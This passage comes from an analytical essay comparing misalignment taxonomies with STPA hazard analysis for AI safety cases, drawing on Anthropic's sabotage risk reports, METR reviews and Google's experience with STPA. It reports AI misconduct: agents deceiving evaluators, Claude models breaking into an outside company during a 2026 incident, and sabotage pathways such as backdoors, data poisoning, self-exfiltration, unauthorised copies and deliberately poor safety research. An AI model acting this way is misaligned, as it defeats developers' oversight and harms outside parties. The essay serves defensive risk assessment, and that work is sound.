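Broad scenarios are also easier to match with incidents. "A warning gets lost" describes what happened at OpenAI, but it would also describe an unread message in a hospital. Researchers could test this by asking judges to compare the same 35 scenarios with accidents that didn't involve AI. If the judges found just as many matches, the two full matches on delay would be weak evidence that the analysis had identified anything specific to AI companies.

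### How much the incidents can settle

Two companies supplied most of the evidence about their own mistakes. The METR investigation provides some independent support for the account of the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, but its three investigators had only six days on site. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside METR's scope, so the formal analyses' two full matches on delay depend on OpenAI's account alone.

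According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a fuller inquiry should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address its cause. The answers could change the verdicts on behaviour. For example, if the agents' cooperation came mainly from flawed rewards, it would be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralisation, though still no baseline route would describe it.

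The matches look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote the baseline's story of a model that learns to deceive its evaluators. Yet she titled her personal account on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A list can contain the right cause without leading even the person who described it to expect a particular incident.

The harms were also far smaller than the catastrophes in the taxonomies, and most of the thirteen routes had little chance of appearing. Gradual disempowerment would take place across a whole society, so a test lasting a few days would not show it. A deceptively aligned model might behave perfectly in every test and leave nothing for a company to report. So the absence of such cases from the 2026 incidents is not a good reason to remove those routes from a safety case.

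## Costs and benefits for safety-case authors

Hazard analysis takes time that a safety team could otherwise spend testing the model or building safeguards. Whether it is worth the time depends partly on how good the author's list of routes to harm would be without it. The risk reports that developers have begun to publish give some idea of how good that list would be.

### How developers choose their routes

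In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company may face under its own safety policy. The report covers Claude Opus 4 and similar models and concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. It supports this conclusion with three general claims about the model and a separate analysis of nine pathways to harm.

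Four of the nine pathways concern AI research. The model could do safety research badly on purpose, sabotage particular safety projects, hide backdoors in code to help later misaligned models, or poison those models' training data. It could also leak its developer's secrets, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. Finally, it could sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

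In its introduction, Anthropic says it concentrates the analysis on use inside the company or a major government because the model would probably have the most power there. The introduction doesn't name a method for finding pathways within those settings.

The pathways describe what a misaligned model could do, while most of the thirteen baseline routes explain how a model becomes misaligned. Anthropic addresses that earlier stage in one of its general claims, that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions. The report excludes sycophancy and threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. The second exclusion probably rules out the baseline route in which a misaligned AI has a human accomplice.

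The other two general claims are that Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks and can't reliably hide evidence of what it did during them. These claims lower the estimate of *u*, the risk from unlisted routes, because a model that makes mistakes in long plans and leaves evidence would probably also fail at a route missing from the list of nine. Anthropic acknowledges that the claims are less reassuring about harm from a single action, so a missing route matters most if it is short, like deleting a database.

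In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that low risk on all nine pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall, and rated both the reasoning and the information behind this claim as sufficient. It disagreed mainly with the claim about covering tracks. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal, although it considered this unlikely.

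METR's agreement is useful evidence, since its reviewers saw the unredacted report and questioned Anthropic's staff. But the reviewers and the authors have probably read much of the same alignment literature, so they could share a blind spot. For example, none of the nine pathways describes a model that breaks into an outside company because it thinks the company is part of a test, as Claude models did in 2026. This omission isn't a mistake, since the pilot report covered an earlier model and only catastrophic harm. But an author who copied its pathways into a broader safety case would have missed that route.

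Anthropic followed the pilot with two reports in February 2026, a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the version of the Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February and a revision it received 20 days later, on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the broader report's section on automated research, because it expected Anthropic to change the text. Authors on this schedule can't do a new five-month hazard analysis for every version, so they need one they can update.

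Developers' general safety frameworks are no more specific about method. Mylius found that they mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He recommends that each developer publish its method so that outsiders can better judge its claims about risk.

### What the law and the guidance ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories that provide the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for modeling systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that experts don't agree on what it means. They say California's SB 53 also leaves the details of risk assessment largely open. A developer therefore has considerable freedom to choose between a taxonomy and a formal method.

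The Code gives more guidance on where to look for sources of risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that the Code covers a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances, and other sources of risk such as its configuration and context. They find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities. Taxonomies of misalignment mostly cover propensities. To cover affordances and context, an author has to know which tools and permissions the model has and who can change them, all of which an STPA control structure can record.

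Ziosi and colleagues also summarise advice from a 2023 review by Koessler and Schuett, who recommend risk taxonomies to reduce blind spots and give everyone involved a shared picture. But Koessler and Schuett warn that taxonomies take a long time to develop and, when there is little empirical data, can seem more complete than they are. For very uncertain risks, they suggest a fishbone diagram, in which the analyst starts with a consequence and works backwards through branches of possible causes. They consider these diagrams unsuitable for non-linear interactions, such as competition between developers.

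Ziosi and colleagues don't endorse a particular method. They say that frontier AI strains techniques designed for bounded, predictable systems, and they list the identification of complex interactions and unknown risks as an open problem. Their most practical advice is that a company's risk register, which records the risks it has identified, should also state the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and what changed between versions. Safety-case authors could do this even if they used only a taxonomy, and a reviewer might then notice that nobody had considered outside testing partners.

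### What STPA has cost at Google

Much of the evidence on cost comes from Google, which has used STPA on its own software. In a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months. Mylius reports that they found defects and judged that an analysis done at the start would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. The work took five person-months if "part-time" means half-time, or about two if it means one day a week.

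The pilot shows that a small team can find real defects without a large budget. It is weaker evidence that STPA would have prevented the incidents, because they had already happened and the engineers may have known what to look for. Somebody would also have had to believe the warnings and fix the defects in time. Thomas, one of the two people who reported the result, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The pilot can't show that STPA was the better use of the time, because nobody else spent the same number of hours on an alternative, such as rereading old incident reports.

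Google's later estimates are lower. In an article published by USENIX, a computing association, the company's reliability engineers say an analysis takes "engineer-weeks" and that they have found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems. They illustrate the method with a 2021 outage. An automatic tool reduced the computing quotas of services that seemed not to need them, and it received a figure far too low for one critical service. The tool delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene if it was wrong, but nobody received notice. The reduction then took effect and caused the outage.

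A safety case for an AI agent could rely on a 24-hour delay before risky actions, even if the developer forgot to show the waiting actions to the staff on duty. An STPA analyst would ask what feedback those staff receive, whereas an author working from a taxonomy might record only that the delay exists.

The example that needed the least work took about 50 hours. Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, describe an analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI for Google's divisions. Two facilitators and the programme's owner each spent about an hour a week on it for four months. Their control structure had only five boxes, but it helped them see that the programme's leaders needed better status updates. Ram and Holthaus call the analysis accurate but "not exhaustive".

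These figures exclude the time it takes to learn the method. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says that two days weren't enough to teach people to draw a useful control structure, especially at the right level of abstraction. A later three-day workshop filled up quickly, but only about half of those registered came, and most attendees didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google's "engineer-weeks" are therefore probably weeks of an experienced analyst's time. Mylius thinks that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks, but an alignment researcher may need longer.

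Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA takes much less time and money than traditional methods. Students in a Stuttgart study needed more time for STPA than for FMEA or fault trees, so any saving may depend on the system or on the analyst's experience.

Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* discusses efforts by the company's staff to adapt "pure" STPA and make it more practical for commercial software. Shortcuts make sense for a business, but a safety-case author who skips some of STPA's prompts cannot claim that the analysts considered every one.

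### From the analysis to the safety case

Mylius sets out eight steps for turning an STPA into a safety case. For the hospital agent, they would look like this:

1. The author states the top-level claim that the agent is safe to use in this hospital.
2. The author breaks this claim down by listing the losses that the hospital considers unacceptable.
3. Each loss gets its own claim, such as "the agent will not destroy patient records".
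4. The author lists the hazards that could lead to each loss. One is the agent changing live records when nobody can stop it.
5. The author argues that particular control actions prevent each hazard. Here, the monitoring team can put the agent on hold.
6. The author lists the ways each control action could be unsafe. The team might not impose a hold while the agent is deleting live records.
7. The author lists the loss scenarios that could explain this. Perhaps the team's screen shows the live database as a test copy.
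8. The author gives evidence that the hospital has dealt with each scenario, such as a drill in which staff had to tell the two databases apart.

Mylius argues that this pattern builds confidence that the safety case hasn't missed any causes. The argument is most convincing for steps 6 and 7, where STPA supplies fixed prompts. The lists of losses and hazards in steps 2 and 4 have to come from somewhere else. A taxonomy can help list the hazards, and can help with step 7 when the controller is the agent itself. For example, specification gaming could explain why the agent decides to delete the records.

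The pattern also reduces the work of revision. When the hospital adds a control action, the author works through the branches below it and can often leave the rest of the evidence unchanged.

Mylius suggests developers test STPA in a small pilot before adopting it more widely. One or two people would choose a single threat model, learn the method if necessary and interview staff who know the system. They would draw the control structure, list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and compare these with the hazards the company has already identified. The company would then assess any new hazards, develop safeguards and repeat the analysis to check whether the safeguards work. Finally, it would weigh the cost against the number of new scenarios and the severity of the losses.

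The pilot would be more informative if the company froze its existing list before the analysts started. Otherwise somebody could add a hazard halfway through and make the old list look better than it was. The company should also pay for an informal search of the same length by different staff, for comparison.

### When the analysis pays for itself

Suppose an STPA takes six person-months, including the time of the staff interviewed, and each person-month costs $30,000, for a total of $180,000. The analysts produce 20 findings, but only the new and refined ones count as useful. All the money and risk figures in this example are invented.

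Each useful finding concerns a route that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500 million loss over the life of the safety case. Fixing the problem removes 80 per cent of that risk, so the expected saving is

0.0001 × 0.8 × $500 million = $40,000.

The analysis breaks even at 180,000 / 40,000 = 4.5 useful findings, so it pays for itself if at least five of the 20 are useful, meaning no more than 15 are relabelled.

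| Share of findings relabelled | Useful findings out of 20 | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 13, as in the two developer case studies | About 15 | $600,000 | $420,000 |
| 9 in 16, as in the table by Barrett and colleagues | About 9 | $360,000 | $180,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 2 | $80,000 | −$100,000 |

The first two rows are probably optimistic, since a full worksheet would contain more relabelled findings. The calculation also excludes the cost of fixing the problems.

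A stricter test compares the STPA in the second row with an informal review that takes just as long. If that review would have produced six useful findings, the STPA's advantage is only three findings, worth $120,000. If it would have produced ten, the company should have chosen the informal review.

The financial cost of an STPA hardly matters when the potential loss is catastrophic. If the loss would be $1 trillion, a single useful finding has an expected value of $80 million, so the STPA would be worth its cost even with a 1 in 400 chance of producing one. But much other safety work would also be worth its cost. A developer is likely to run out of qualified people before it runs out of worthwhile projects, so the author has to consider what else those people could do in six months.

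For example, nine useful findings reduce the probability of the loss by 9 × 0.0001 × 0.8, or 0.072 percentage points. Suppose the same people could instead build an independent gate that checks the agent's actions, and that all unlisted routes together carry a risk of 0.3 per cent. A gate that blocks half of that risk reduces it by 0.15 percentage points, about twice as much as the STPA. If the gate blocks less than about a quarter, the STPA reduces risk more. The two also work well together, because an analyst who asks who can change the gate may discover that the agent can switch it off.

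### Doubts about doing more

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases, at least if powerful AI arrives soon. His reasons, as Mylius reports them, are that adequate security is hard to achieve and scheming models are hard to deal with. If Greenblatt is right, companies will deploy models without strong evidence that their lists of routes are complete, which makes a method meant to give better coverage somewhat less appealing.

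Mylius replies that loss scenarios would still improve an ordinary risk assessment. The pilot report on Opus 4 supports him to some extent. Anthropic didn't give a precise probability of sabotage because its staff didn't think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one, but the report still discusses research and safeguards that could strengthen its argument. Similarly, a new loss scenario can lead a company to improve a safeguard even if nobody knows how many other scenarios are missing.

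Paperwork can also crowd out safety work. Mylius takes this lesson from the Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, and advises analysts to keep STPA "action-focused". One way is to have analysts state, for every finding, which claim, test or safeguard it would change and who will change it. They could then drop a relabelled finding without writing several pages about it.

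Expert time is harder to save. A control structure with 24 control actions could lead to 384 broad scenarios. At 15 minutes each, three experts would need 96 hours to discuss them all, or 288 person-hours, before anyone designed a safeguard or gathered evidence. Mylius expects language models to do some of the work, since STPA divides it into small tasks with a written record. But the experts would still have to check the results, and a model can produce scenarios faster than people can read them.

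A long list of scenarios may also create false confidence. The Google engineers writing for USENIX call STPA a "simple and comprehensive" way to structure the search for all the scenarios behind an unsafe action. A manager might well trust a worksheet with 384 scenarios more than a taxonomy with 13 routes, even if the control structure left out every outside partner. Koessler and Schuett's warning about taxonomies therefore applies to formal methods too. Safety-case authors can reduce this risk by listing the people, systems and activities they did not analyse alongside the number of scenarios.

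### Three ways to build the list

An author could rely on a taxonomy alone, add an STPA of the most important safeguards, or try to work through every control action. The effort estimates below are rough guesses based on Google's experience.

| Approach | Effort | Main strength | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy only | Days to a few weeks | Explains how training can produce a misaligned model | Slow decisions, unclear authority, safeguards nobody has checked |
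| Taxonomy plus targeted STPA | A few more weeks for an experienced analyst | Also tests the safeguards on which the safety case depends | Faults in parts of the organisation that the analyst didn't examine |
| Taxonomy plus full enumeration | Several months, plus updates | Considers every control action in the diagram | Anything missing from the diagram; important findings buried among trivial ones |

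A taxonomy may be enough when the safety case rests on what the model can't do, or when the model has little power to act. A chatbot that can't run commands or change files has few control actions to analyse. But arguments from inability will weaken as models improve. Anthropic expects that models in the relatively near future may be able to subvert many of the tests and safeguards it used for Opus 4. Authors will then have to rely more on safeguards that still work against a capable and uncooperative model, which an STPA can examine.

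For a targeted STPA, Mylius suggests choosing one loss and considering only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. The analyst still needs a detailed control structure, so the narrower scope saves work later, when there are fewer scenarios to investigate. In one of Anthropic's pathways, for example, a model keeps running inside the company without permission. An analyst could ask who can start a new copy of the model, who would notice an unfamiliar copy at the weekend, and whether that person has the authority to shut it down. The answers would apply whether the model was deceptively aligned or had learned to start extra copies because they helped it finish tasks.

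Suppose, in the second row of the break-even example, a targeted STPA costs a quarter as much as the full one but produces five of its nine useful findings. It costs $45,000 and saves $200,000. Continuing to full enumeration costs another $135,000 and produces four more useful findings, worth $160,000. The extra work gains only $25,000, and it would lose money if it produced three findings instead of four. If drawing the control structure takes up most of the time, the targeted version will cost more than this and continuing will cost less, so the case for continuing becomes stronger.

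Full enumeration makes the most sense when a mistake would have severe consequences and the developer can reuse the analysis. An agent that runs part of a power grid under the same operating rules for years is a good candidate. The method is less suitable for a coding agent whose permissions change every month, because much of the worksheet could be out of date before anyone finished it.

A developer can begin with a targeted STPA and sort the findings against the taxonomy as they come in, before deciding how far to take the analysis. If the last dozen findings all restate entries already in the taxonomy, analysing the remaining control actions probably isn't worth several more months. The analysts should continue if they keep finding routes to harm that the taxonomy doesn't include.
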